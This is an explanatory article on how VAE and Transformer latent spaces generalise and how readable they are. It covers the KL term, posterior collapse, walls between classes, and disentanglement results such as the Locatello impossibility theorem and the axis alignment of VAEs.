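# Generalisation and transparency in the latent representations of VAEs and Transformers

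## What do latent space, generalisation and transparency mean?

A latent space is the set of vectors, or lists of numbers, that a machine-learning model uses to represent its inputs internally. The model turns an input such as a picture or a sentence into these vectors and computes its output from them. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) and Transformers both do this. A VAE compresses each input into one short vector and rebuilds the input from it. Scientists use VAEs to map and generate images, spectra and molecules. Transformers are the networks inside today's large language models.

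In both cases the numbers are continuous, and a small change in them usually makes only a small change in the output. This helps a model handle inputs that were not in its training data. It does little to show what any single number stands for, because training never required each number to stand for anything in particular. Whether these two facts are related depends on what "generalise" and "readable" mean, and both words have several meanings.

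### Autoencoders and VAEs

The greyscale pictures in a collection might each show a single disc on a black background, with only the disc's size and brightness differing between pictures. Researchers call such underlying quantities factors of variation. Each picture has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixel values, but two numbers would be enough to describe it.

An autoencoder learns a short description of this kind without labels for size or brightness. One network, the encoder, takes the 4,096 pixel values and outputs a latent vector, here of two numbers. A second network, the decoder, takes those two numbers and outputs 4,096 pixel values. Training compares the decoder's picture with the original and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference. Engineers call the latent vector the bottleneck because the decoder receives only these two numbers about each picture.

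That procedure does not fix the layout of the latent space. The encoder could scatter the pictures over isolated points, and the decoder could learn to decode those points but produce nonsense between them. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) says that a useful latent space should have continuity, meaning that similar inputs get nearby latent vectors, and completeness, meaning that every latent vector decodes to something meaningful.

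The VAE, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), changes the encoder's output from a point to a probability distribution. For each latent coordinate the encoder gives a mean μ and a variance σ². The model then draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and computes the latent value

z = μ + σε

The decoder receives z. The same disc therefore lands on a slightly different point every time, and the decoder has to draw it acceptably from all of them. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

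loss = E[−log p(x|z)] + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the picture and z is the latent vector. The encoder's distribution for that picture is q(z|x), and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original picture given z. E is the average over the random draws of z. The first term is the reconstruction error. If the decoder's distribution is Gaussian with a fixed variance, this term is the squared difference between the original picture and its reconstruction, up to a scale and a constant.

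The second term involves the prior p(z), a fixed distribution that the designer chooses in advance, normally the standard Gaussian. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It is zero only when the two are equal. For Gaussian encodings with independent coordinates it has a simple form, summed over the coordinates j:

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

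Suppose the encoder places a large disc at μ = 1.5 on one coordinate with σ = 0.2. This encoding is precise and far from the centre, and its KL term is about 2.25. A vaguer encoding, with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8, has a KL term of about 0.17. The term is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, but if the encoder outputs these values for every picture, the latent vector carries no information about the disc, a failure known as posterior collapse. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) therefore treat the KL term as an upper limit on how much information about each picture can pass through the bottleneck.

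The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. Kingma and Welling's original model has β = 1, and the name β-VAE usually refers to models with a larger value. Reported values of β are not comparable across studies. In the objective that Kalinin (2026) analyses in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, β appears only multiplied by the variance of the decoder's Gaussian, so doubling that variance has the same effect on the balance as doubling β.

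### Transformers

A language model based on a Transformer instead takes some text and predicts what comes next. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The disc is large and dim." becomes about seven tokens, counting the full stop.

For each token the model keeps a vector that researchers call the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token, together with information about the token's position. Every layer then adds two updates to it:

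new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

This picture of one shared vector that every component reads from and adds to comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021). The attention update brings in information from the current and earlier positions (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). At the token "dim", for example, it can add the information that the sentence is about a disc. The MLP update comes from a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. This network multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get a layer of hidden units (the MLP neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. After the last layer, one more matrix (the unembedding) turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities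 for the next token.

The values that the network computes along the way are its activations. A neuron is a fixed piece of the architecture, while a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rightly describes features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, so "the text concerns brightness" might correspond to a particular mixture of many coordinates. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as superposition.

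A Transformer's activations form a latent space in the broad sense, but they lack three properties of a VAE's latent vector.

Transformer activations have no prior because ordinary next-token training contains no term that pulls them towards a known distribution. We therefore can't expect a random vector drawn from a standard Gaussian to resemble the activations the network normally computes.

Transformers also have no single bottleneck. For the seven-token sentence, a 12-layer model computes 7 × 13 = 91 residual-stream vectors, with an initial vector for each token and another after each layer. Attention at later positions can draw on earlier positions at every layer, so the fact that the disc is large need not be encoded in any single vector.

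A Transformer's activations have no decoder of their own to rebuild the sentence. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the final readout instead converts a vector into probabilities for the next token. To find out what a point in a VAE's latent space means, a person can decode it and look at the output. With a Transformer, the person has to alter an activation and see how the predictions change, or train another network to interpret it. Some models combine the two designs. The thesis *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes VAEs that place a low-dimensional latent sentence space between a Transformer encoder and a Transformer decoder.

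### Three kinds of generalisation, and consistency

A model generalises when it behaves correctly on inputs outside its training data. How impressive this is depends on how the new inputs differ from the training inputs.

The mildest form of generalisation is to new examples of the same kind. For example, the training set contains many discs of all sizes and brightnesses, and the test set contains other discs from the same source.

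Generalising to new combinations of familiar features is harder. Suppose the training pictures include small bright discs, small dim discs and large dim discs, but no large bright ones. A model that handles a large bright disc correctly shows compositional generalisation, because it saw "large" and "bright" in training but never together. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) tests this by removing one corner of the grid of factor values from the training set.

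In a shifted distribution, the test inputs contain values or conditions that training lacked altogether. The discs may be larger than any in the training set (extrapolation) or fall in a gap between training sizes (interpolation), or the camera may have added blur. Schott and colleagues found that when a factor was outside its training range, their models tended to predict a value inside that range. With the discs, such a model would predict that a giant disc was the largest size in the training set.

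In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) order most of these cases by an index c, the minimum number of factor values that a test picture must share with its closest training picture. For the discs, which have two factors, c = 2 is the ordinary test, c = 1 tests new combinations, and c = 0 allows sizes and brightnesses that never occurred in training. They trained more than 5,000 vision models on six datasets. Almost every model was perfect at the highest c, none generalised properly at c = 0, and in between accuracy mostly rose with c. Saying that a model "generalises well" is therefore not very informative without specifying the test.

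Consistency is a separate property of the latent space, meaning that nearby latent vectors decode to similar, valid outputs. A continuous decoder always gives similar outputs for sufficiently close vectors, but Kalinin points out that those outputs need not occur in the data or be physically possible. For example, a good decoder draws a medium disc at the point halfway between a small disc and a large one, but halfway between a disc and a square it may draw a faint overlay of the two. This overlay changes smoothly as the latent vector moves, yet it matches no real picture. Consistency also does not guarantee compositional generalisation, because a decoder can vary smoothly across all the discs in its training data and still have no latent vector that gives a large, bright one.

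### Transparency

Transparency is the degree to which a person can say what a part of a representation stands for and predict what changing it will do. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025), a survey of autoencoders for language, lists four properties of a good representation that make this idea precise enough to test. The survey defines them for sentences, with factors such as sentiment and tense, but the definitions also apply to discs.

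Two different codes could describe the disc. Code A stores its area and brightness. Code B stores its area and the total light it gives off, which is area times brightness. Both use two numbers, and both let a decoder draw the disc perfectly.

*Faithfulness* requires that a simple function, preferably a linear one, can recover each factor from the latent vector, and that the decoded output shows the same value with high probability. Code A passes trivially. Code B also passes, although recovering brightness requires dividing total light by area, which is not a linear operation.

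*Factor-specific subspaces* (the survey's term is "task attribute geometry") means that the latent space splits into separate parts, one for each factor plus a remainder, and changing one factor moves the vector only within that factor's part. In code A, enlarging a disc changes only the first number. In code B, it changes both numbers, because a larger disc of the same brightness gives off more light.

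*Compositionality* requires reusable steps. In code A, adding 0.5 to the second number brightens any disc by 0.5. In code B, the step depends on the disc's size. The same brightening takes 0.5 more total light for a disc of area 1 and 2 more for a disc of area 4. Applying the step for the smaller disc to the larger one would raise its brightness by only 0.125.

*Localised control* means a person can set one factor to a chosen value while the others stay the same, within a stated tolerance. Setting the second number of code A to 0.7 gives every disc a brightness of 0.7. The same edit in code B gives a brightness of 0.7 for a disc of area 1 but 0.175 for a disc of area 4.

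So a representation can contain all the relevant information and still be hard to read and even harder to edit. The four properties are less strict than disentanglement, which Burgess and colleagues define as a representation whose single units respond to single factors. Consider a third code that stores area plus brightness and area minus brightness. Neither number represents area or brightness alone, but the code has all four properties, because brightness still has its own direction, at an angle to the axes, and moving along that direction leaves area unchanged. Showing that single coordinates are unreadable therefore doesn't show that the whole representation is.

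This matters especially for Transformers, where in theory the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some coordinates do stand out in practice, and tentatively attributes this to a detail of the Adam optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights during training.

All four definitions also require a list of factors. Whoever generated the disc pictures has that list, but nobody has a complete one for a language model, so a researcher must propose features before testing whether the model represents them faithfully or allows control over them.

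### What "trade-off" can mean

Zhang and colleagues compare architectures and conclude that there is a "fundamental trade-off between continuity, discreteness and interpretability". A "trade-off" between generalisation and transparency can refer to three different claims, any one of which could be true without the others.

The training pressures that make a latent space smooth may also push several factors into one coordinate. *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) notes that standard VAEs often entangle attributes such as shape, orientation and brightness. This fits a causal link but does not establish it, since an autoencoder with no KL term isn't trained to separate size from brightness either. A proper test would vary only the smoothing pressure and measure how much the factors mix.

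**Readability reduces performance.** Testing this claim means comparing a more readable model with a less readable one on the task both were built for. If it is true, a more readable VAE would produce blurrier discs, and a more readable Transformer would make worse next-token predictions. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) reports that raising β above 1 in the β-VAE improves disentanglement but worsens reconstruction. This is good evidence about one method, but β penalises all information in the latent vector, readable or not, so another method might avoid the loss.

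**Readability changes generalisation.** The change could be for better or worse, but most researchers who work on disentanglement have hoped for a benefit, because a model that represents size and brightness separately should handle a new combination of them, such as a large bright disc. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) supports this hope. It fine-tuned several vision Transformers (Transformers that process images) on pictures in which each shape appeared in only two colours. Models that separated shape from colour more cleanly did better on familiar combinations, new combinations and a shifted distribution. However, the models also differed in their pre-training, which could account for both the separation and the scores. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) found that even when the factors are fully separate at the bottleneck, later layers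 usually mix them again, and the model fails on new combinations.

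## Why does a continuous latent space give consistent outputs?

A continuous decoder guarantees little by itself, because two latent vectors might have to lie within 0.0001 of each other to give similar outputs. A VAE's latent space is usually much smoother than that, because training adds noise to every latent vector and the KL term stops the encoder from making the noise negligible.

### How noise and the KL term smooth the decoder

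Suppose two discs have the same size but different brightness, 0.4 and 0.6. On one latent coordinate, the encoder places the first at μ = 0 and the second at μ = 0.5, both with σ = 0.5. The two bell curves overlap heavily, so the decoder often receives almost the same z for both discs, and it can draw only one picture for each z. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* that the picture that minimises the squared error is the average of all the training pictures, each weighted by how likely the encoder is to send it to that z.

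With these two discs, the best decoder raises the brightness from 0.495 to 0.505 as z goes from 0.2 to 0.3. If σ were 0.05 instead, the encodings would hardly overlap, and the same step would raise the brightness from 0.40 to 0.60. The amount of noise therefore determines how quickly the output can change with z.

For a decoder that changes little across the width of one encoding, Kalinin writes the effect of the noise as a penalty on the decoder's slope. With independent noise on each coordinate j it is

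extra loss ≈ (1/2τ²) Σⱼ σⱼ² ‖∂f/∂zⱼ‖²

where f(z) is the decoder's output and τ² is the variance of the decoder's Gaussian. The noisier a coordinate is, the more a steep decoder costs along it.

Training on reconstruction error alone would remove this penalty by shrinking σ to zero. When Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers with the same kind of noisy encoder in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, the encoder's variance tended to zero as they lowered β towards zero. The KL term prevents this because it contains −ln σ², which grows without limit as σ shrinks.

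The KL term also discourages the encoder from keeping σ at 0.5 and spreading the pictures far apart, with one at 0, the next at 100 and so on. An encoding at μ = 100 has a KL term of about 5,000. Kalinin derives an exact condition on the spread. Stretching the whole latent space by some factor leaves the reconstructions unchanged if the decoder undoes the stretch, so only the KL term determines the scale. At the optimum, each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 over all the data, counting the noise, so all the encodings have to fit within a fixed overall spread.

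The limited room in the latent space also explains why similar pictures end up close together. Some encodings must overlap, and where two overlap the decoder has to average their pictures, which adds an error proportional to the squared difference between them. The loss is therefore lowest when the overlapping pictures look alike. In Kalinin's calculations with the average images of handwritten digits, similar digits tended to become neighbours.

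### Posterior collapse

If the KL term has too much weight, the result is posterior collapse, and the decoder draws the average picture for every z. This collapsed state is perfectly smooth and useless. Neither network can improve on it alone by a small change: the encoder gains nothing by sending information that the decoder ignores, and the decoder gains nothing by using a z that contains only noise. A small change to both together can lower the loss, however. Li and colleagues calculated when it does, and found that the collapsed state is stable if

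βτ² > λ_max

Here λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, is the variance of the pictures along the direction in pixel space where they vary most.

The predicted threshold was 1 for synthetic Gaussian data, about 23.8 for CIFAR-10 photographs shrunk to 8 × 8 grey pixels, and about 22.2 for Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, modelled with a convolutional network. In experiments on all three, the KL term reached zero close to the predicted threshold. Collapse therefore depends partly on the objective and the data, so better optimisation would not always prevent it.

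Collapse can also be partial. Li and colleagues noticed that different latent coordinates seemed to collapse at different settings. This matches Kalinin's analysis, in which a single linear factor disappears once βτ² exceeds the pixel variance it causes. If size accounts for more pixel variance than brightness does in a collection of discs, raising β will remove brightness first.

### Does limiting information limit overfitting?

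Smoothness should help with new examples of the same kind, since the encoder places a disc of unfamiliar brightness among the training discs and the decoder draws something between them. A second argument, from Alemi and colleagues, is that a code carrying only a few bits about each input has no room for the details that would identify individual training examples, so the network can't rely on memorising them.

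Their classifier encodes an image x as a noisy vector z and predicts the label y from z. Training aims to maximise

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another. Computing I(Z;X) directly is usually impractical, so they put the KL term of a VAE in its place as an upper limit. They show that the ordinary VAE is a special case of an unsupervised version of their method.

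On the MNIST handwritten digits, the paper's best model misclassified 1.13% of test images, against 1.38% for the same kind of network without the bottleneck. The network overfitted when β was very small. When β exceeded about 0.01, the code held less than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits, and the error rose sharply. The best results came with codes of roughly 10 to 100 bits, several times more than the label requires. The gain was modest. A rival method, which penalises overconfident predictions, had already reached 1.17%, and the paper doesn't present the bottleneck as the best regulariser.

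Later theory gives the argument some support. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from demonstrations, adapts a bound on the gap between training error and test error. The bound grows with the information that the code carries about the input beyond what the robot's action requires, and with the information that the encoder holds about its training set. Because this is only an upper bound, it implies that a low-information code limits the gap, but not that a high-information code will do badly.

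A model can memorise a great deal and still predict well. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compared five learning methods that all fitted 4,096 training labels almost perfectly, including the wrong ones. Nikolaou proves that every method which fits its labels exactly stores the same amount of label noise, about 2,400 bits in this case. Yet on new inputs, the error above the unavoidable minimum ranged from 0.1 percentage points, for a method built to ignore its memorised labels, to 13 points for a decision tree, with a random forest at 0.5 points. The methods differed in how much their predictions on new inputs depended on the particular training sample. These results show that memorising need not lead to overfitting, but they don't refute the claim about latent codes, because Nikolaou measures information about labels in the whole trained model.

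In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) trained around 500 networks of eight architectures on five datasets and estimated I(X;Z), or a closely related quantity, for their latent codes. In the networks with learned noise, which resemble those of Alemi and colleagues, loosening the information limit raised both the information in the code and the accuracy. In the networks with fixed noise, information and accuracy were almost unrelated. Low information also did not reliably mean that inputs of the same class were tightly clustered, because a network can lower the information by adding noise to scattered encodings.

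Limiting information can therefore reduce overfitting when a network has far too much freedom, as it did on MNIST. But the number of bits in a code is a poor predictor of how well the network will generalise, and we cannot infer from it what the decoder will output for points between the encodings.

### Two classes on one coordinate

Kalinin (2026) answers that last question exactly for a small case. The data contain only two equally common pictures, which are +a and −a after centring. The encoder uses one latent coordinate and maps the pictures to Gaussians with means m and −m, respectively, and the same standard deviation s.

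The best decoder is again the weighted average. At a point z the odds in favour of the first picture are exp(2mz/s²), and averaging +a and −a with these odds gives

f(z) = a · tanh(z/ℓ), with ℓ = s²/m

The decoder reproduces one of the two pictures almost perfectly when z is far from zero on either side. Near zero it outputs a blend of both, which Kalinin calls a wall. The length ℓ measures the wall's width. At z = ℓ the output is 88% one picture and 12% the other.

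The condition on total variance gives m² + s² = 1, which leaves a single unknown, k = m²/s². This is the squared distance of each class from the centre, measured in encoding widths. Substituting it into the VAE loss and dividing by β gives

L(k) = R · g(k) + ½ ln(1 + k)

In the first part, g(k) is the share of the reconstruction error that remains at separation k. It equals 1 when the classes coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. The constant R = a²/(2βτ²) measures how much the difference between the two pictures matters relative to the KL term, which is the second part. A smaller β gives a larger R.

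For small k, g(k) is about 1 − k, and the loss becomes R − (R − ½)k. When R is below ½, any separation raises the loss and the classes stay merged. Separation starts to lower the loss once R passes ½, the value it takes when a² = βτ². Li and colleagues' collapse threshold is the same, since a² is the variance of this two-picture dataset.

For large R, the best separation satisfies

k ≈ 2 ln R + ln k + ln(π/2)

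Solving this for three values of R gives:

| R | k | Class centre m | Encoding width s | Wall width ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 12.2 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 22.0 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

β is ten times smaller in the second row than in the first. The class centres hardly move, because the variance condition already keeps them near ±1. The encodings become narrower, and the wall thins by about 40%. The wall still has some width for any β above zero.

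The separation grows only logarithmically because the overlap shrinks exponentially. Once two bell curves barely overlap, moving them further apart removes almost no error but still adds to the KL term. Latent distance is therefore a poor measure of how different two pictures are. For example, making the pictures ten times as different can raise R from 100 to 10,000, but this increases the distance between the classes by only about a third, measured in encoding widths.

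### Where smoothness misleads

Interpolating between two classes means crossing the wall between them, where the outputs are blends that match nothing in the data. Kalinin counts a point as part of the wall when neither class has more than a 90% share there. By that definition, a straight path between two class centres spends 5–15% of its length in each wall it crosses, for R between 10 and 10,000. In a twenty-frame animation, that is one to three blended frames. A curved path can go around the walls of other classes, but it still has to cross the one between its endpoints.

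Extra latent dimensions don't remove the wall. With two classes, the best solution leaves the added coordinates unused, and the wall becomes a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Other continuous generators have the same problem, because a continuous map from a Gaussian to two separate families of pictures must also produce some outputs in between. A steeper map can make these outputs rarer but can't eliminate them. Replacing the Gaussian prior with one that has two peaks also makes them rarer, because fewer samples fall near the wall.

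Over the same range of R, between 4% and 11% of random draws from a standard Gaussian prior fall in the wall. Encoded training pictures land there less often, by a factor of roughly R. At R = 100, sampling from the prior therefore produces blends about a hundred times as often as such points occurred in training. A separate classifier won't necessarily expose the problem, because it can give a confident label to a picture from a region with almost no data.

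Rare classes also distort the map. The variance condition pushes a rare class away from the centre, and its encodings become narrow, often forming a small island surrounded by a common class. In Kalinin's calculation at R = 1,000, a class that makes up 5% of the data receives only 0.2% of the prior, so only about two in a thousand generated pictures would belong to it. The model may still reconstruct the rare pictures accurately, in which case the average reconstruction error won't show this shortage.

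Some rare classes never get their own region of the latent space. For a class that makes up 1% of the data, a separate region lowers the loss once R passes about 1.9, but the merged state stays stable until R reaches about 12.6. Between these values, training that starts with the classes merged can leave them merged. Li and colleagues' collapse threshold gives only the upper value because they considered only small changes to the collapsed state.

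A rare state may also resemble a blend of two common ones. Kalinin used circles and squares as the common shapes and a rounded square as the rare one. When the rounded square appeared infrequently, the model often represented it inside the wall instead of in its own region. A scientist who discarded all ambiguous latent points as artefacts would also discard these rounded squares. The result also depended on how the loss compared pictures. When Kalinin blurred the shapes before comparing them, in several cases the rounded square moved from an island or a separate layer into the wall.

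Continuous factors can leave gaps as well. Kalinin trained two-dimensional VAEs on randomly rotated images of the digits 0, 1 and 8. The encodings of each digit formed a ring, and the decoder produced an average over all rotations at its centre, which does not match the digit at any angle. Lowering β should shrink this kind of gap much faster than a wall, because in the idealised ring the centre's share of the prior falls with the square of β, while a wall's share falls only logarithmically.

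### How far trained networks follow the model

Kalinin also trained a VAE with two latent coordinates on small images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, using β values of 2, 4, 8 and 16 and three random starts for each. Kalinin fitted one Gaussian per digit to the encoded means μ to locate the wall.

As β rose, the two classes moved closer together until they were barely separate, as the theory predicts. At the same time, the measured wall narrowed, although it should have widened.

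Kalinin attributes this mainly to the measurement, because the fit used only the means and left out the noise around them. Near collapse, the means shrink into a small region while each encoding stays broad. Suppose the class centres sit at ±0.1, the means within each class scatter by 0.05, and the encoder's own σ is 0.98. The scatter alone gives a wall width of 0.05²/0.1 = 0.025. Adding the encoder's variance raises it to about 9.6, so wide that the classes are effectively merged. This explanation is plausible, but variation among digits of the same class and finite training could also contribute. Kalinin therefore presents the experiment as illustrating the loss of class separation, not as confirming the formula for the wall's width.

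The theory assumes that each class is a single picture with a single Gaussian encoding, that the reconstruction error is squared error, and that the decoder is the best possible function. In practice, classes contain variation, decoders have limited capacity, and training may stop before the variance condition holds. The digit network also used a different reconstruction loss, which shifts the collapse threshold. The averaging decoder and the variance condition are exact results under the stated assumptions, but the numerical widths and thresholds apply only to the simplified model and would have to be measured for a real VAE.

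### Smoothness in current image generators

Many image generators first compress pictures with an autoencoder and then train a second model to generate the compressed latents. The autoencoder often has a KL term, but Dieleman (2025), in the blog post *Generative modelling in latent space*, points out that developers almost always scale it down by several orders of magnitude. At full strength, it would limit the information in the latents so much that reconstructions would get worse. Dieleman offers the opinion that the scaled-down term mostly suppresses outliers and keeps the latent values at a reasonable size, and does little to make the latents Gaussian or smooth.

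Their smoothness must then come largely from other sources. Neural networks tend to learn fairly simple functions even without a KL term, which limits how abruptly an encoder's or decoder's output changes. The latents also keep much of the picture's layout. An encoder might turn a 256 × 256 colour image into a 32 × 32 grid of vectors with eight numbers each, and people can often recognise the subject by looking directly at the grid. Varying β in these systems would be a poor test of whether smoothness mixes meanings, because β has so little effect on the smoothness.

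Developers who want smoother latents now add other training terms. EQ-VAE trains the autoencoder so that rotating or rescaling a picture transforms its latent grid in the same way. Dieleman reports that this makes the grid visibly smoother. Other methods train the autoencoder together with a small generative model, or require its latents to predict the features of an existing vision network.

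## Why do the coordinates of a latent space not match human concepts?

A VAE can map a collection of discs smoothly without having a coordinate for size or brightness. Neither the KL term nor the encoder's noise is defined in terms of these properties, and neither determines the direction of the axes if the noise can take any Gaussian shape.

### Rotating size and brightness

Suppose a decoder takes the latent vector (s, b), where s is a disc's size and b its brightness, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If s and b are independent standard Gaussians, they match the prior exactly. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

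u = (s + b)/√2  and  v = (b − s)/√2

A disc that is one standard deviation larger than average, with average brightness, has coordinates (1, 0) in (s, b) and (0.71, −0.71) in (u, v). Across the collection, u and v each have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because u and v are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent, so (u, v) matches the prior as well as (s, b) does.

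A second decoder can undo the rotation by computing s = (u − v)/√2 and b = (u + v)/√2, and then draw the disc as before. The pictures and the reconstruction error stay the same. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, prove that for any decoder, no rotation changes the VAE loss if the prior is the same in all directions and the encoder's distributions rotate with the axes. But raising u by 1 now increases both the disc's size and its brightness by 0.71.

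The rotated space still has directions that correspond to concepts, but they lie at an angle to its axes, as in the code that stored area plus brightness and area minus brightness. Other rearrangements bend the latent space as well as rotating it, and then there may be no straight direction that corresponds to size.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a prior with visible axes does not solve the problem, even though it can rule out some rotations. For example, if s and b were spread evenly over a square, a 45-degree turn would move the corners, and the rotated vectors would no longer match the prior.

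Their theorem applies to any latent vector z with at least two coordinates whose density is a product of one density per coordinate, p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ). For every such z there are infinitely many one-to-one maps h from the latent space to itself with two properties:

- h(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- ∂hᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere, so every new coordinate depends on every old one.

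The proof builds h in three steps. It converts each coordinate to a standard Gaussian by matching percentiles, applies a rotation (or reflection) that mixes all the coordinates, and converts back. For a disc with s = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the Gaussian values are 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.91 and −0.91, and converting back gives (0.82, 0.18). Raising only the brightness to 0.6 changes both new coordinates, to (0.86, 0.23). Over all discs, however, the new coordinates are still independent and evenly spread over the square.

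Suppose some method recovers size and brightness perfectly from the pictures. A second process, whose true factors are the two coordinates of h(s, b), would generate the same distribution of pictures. The method would therefore return the same representation for both processes, and that representation is entangled for the second. More data would not distinguish the two processes, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the result holds even with infinite data.

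The theorem assumes that the method sees only the pictures, without labels or order in time, and that the process that generated them could be anything. Locatello and colleagues leave open that factors can be separated in practice, but conclude that this requires assumptions about the model, which pick out one solution, and assumptions about the data, which make that solution the right one. Similar results date back to 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which aims to recover independent sources from a nonlinear mixture.

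### Why VAEs often separate factors anyway

The usual VAE encoder satisfies the first requirement, though nobody planned it. It draws separate noise for each coordinate, so its Gaussians have diagonal covariance matrices and can be stretched along the axes but not at an angle to them. Rolínek and colleagues assume that engineers chose this form for computational convenience, hence "by accident" in their title.

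The effect is easiest to see with a linear decoder. Probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA) models each picture as x = Wz plus a mean and some pixel noise of variance τ². The best-fitting W is

W = U(Λ − τ²I)^½ R

The columns of U are the principal components, the perpendicular directions in pixel space along which the pictures vary most. Λ is a diagonal matrix of the variances along them, and R is any rotation. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) studies a linear VAE whose encoder has a diagonal covariance. It proves that if the variances in Λ all differ, the VAE's coordinates at the optimum are the individual principal components, in any order and with either sign.

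Suppose τ² = 1, and the pictures have variance 10 along a component for size and variance 2 along a component for brightness. The ideal encoding of a picture then has variance 0.1 in size and 0.5 in brightness, with no correlation between them. If the latent axes are turned by 45 degrees, both variances become 0.3 and the covariance becomes 0.2. A diagonal encoder cannot represent that covariance, so even the best one adds about 0.29 to the loss for every picture (with β = 1). Turning the axes back removes this extra loss. If both components had variance 5, the ideal encoding would have the same variance in every direction, and turning the axes would not change the loss.

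Rolínek and colleagues extend the argument to nonlinear decoders through the decoder's Jacobian J, the table of slopes ∂f/∂zⱼ with one column for each latent coordinate. The encoder's noise adds an error of Σⱼ σⱼ²‖∂f/∂zⱼ‖², which is the slope penalty that also smooths the decoder. The KL term in effect fixes the product of the σⱼ, so the encoder can make some coordinates more precise only by making others less precise.

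In their example, the decoder maps (x, y) to (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y), and the noise adds 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ² to the reconstruction error. If the product σₓσᵧ is fixed at 1, the minimum of this sum is 24.5, which the encoder reaches by storing x more precisely than y. If the latent coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, both affect the output about equally, and the minimum rises to 52.4. The minimum is smallest when the columns of the decoder's Jacobian, J, are perpendicular. Rolínek and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of the VAE loss, in which every coordinate is either encoded precisely or ignored. In their experiments, coordinates fitted this description for at least 90% of training.

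The same paper also tested the mechanism by giving a β-VAE an encoder with a full covariance matrix, which can represent correlated noise. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes that vary in position, size and orientation, the ordinary β-VAE had a disentanglement score of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The version with the full matrix scored 0.12, and an autoencoder with no noise scored 0.09. This experiment is close to the test needed for the first trade-off claim, because both β-VAEs had noise and a KL term, but only the one with diagonal noise, which follows the axes, did clearly better than the plain autoencoder. In this experiment, smoothing did not mix the factors, and with diagonal noise it helped to separate them, although 0.33 is still a low score.

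### Allen's two conditions

Perpendicular columns alone do not make the coordinates independent factors of the data. Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, works out what else is needed. The analysis uses the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian at each latent point:

J = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in latent space. A small step along the i-th of them moves the picture along the i-th column of U, a direction in pixel space, and the singular value sᵢ is the ratio of the two distances. Allen's conditions are:

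- **C1:** V = I, up to order and sign. Changing different latent coordinates moves the picture in perpendicular directions.
- **C2:** ∂sᵢ/∂zⱼ = 0 whenever i ≠ j. How strongly one coordinate affects the picture does not depend on the others.

In pictures of a large lamp on the left and a small lamp on the right, the coordinates meet both conditions if each controls the brightness of one lamp. They change different pixels, and brightening one lamp has the same effect however bright the other is. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees breaks C1, because each coordinate then changes both lamps and the two changes are no longer perpendicular.

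Allen defines disentanglement through the density of the decoded pictures. With a factorised prior, this density can always be written as

p(f(z)) = Πᵢ pᵢ(zᵢ)/sᵢ(z)

Under C1, each term in the product belongs to one latent axis. Under C2, that term depends only on its own coordinate, so the terms describe statistically independent factors. Allen proves that a decoder is disentangled in this sense if and only if C1 and C2 hold almost everywhere. The theorem covers any decoder that is continuous, one-to-one and differentiable almost everywhere, including decoders from models other than VAEs.

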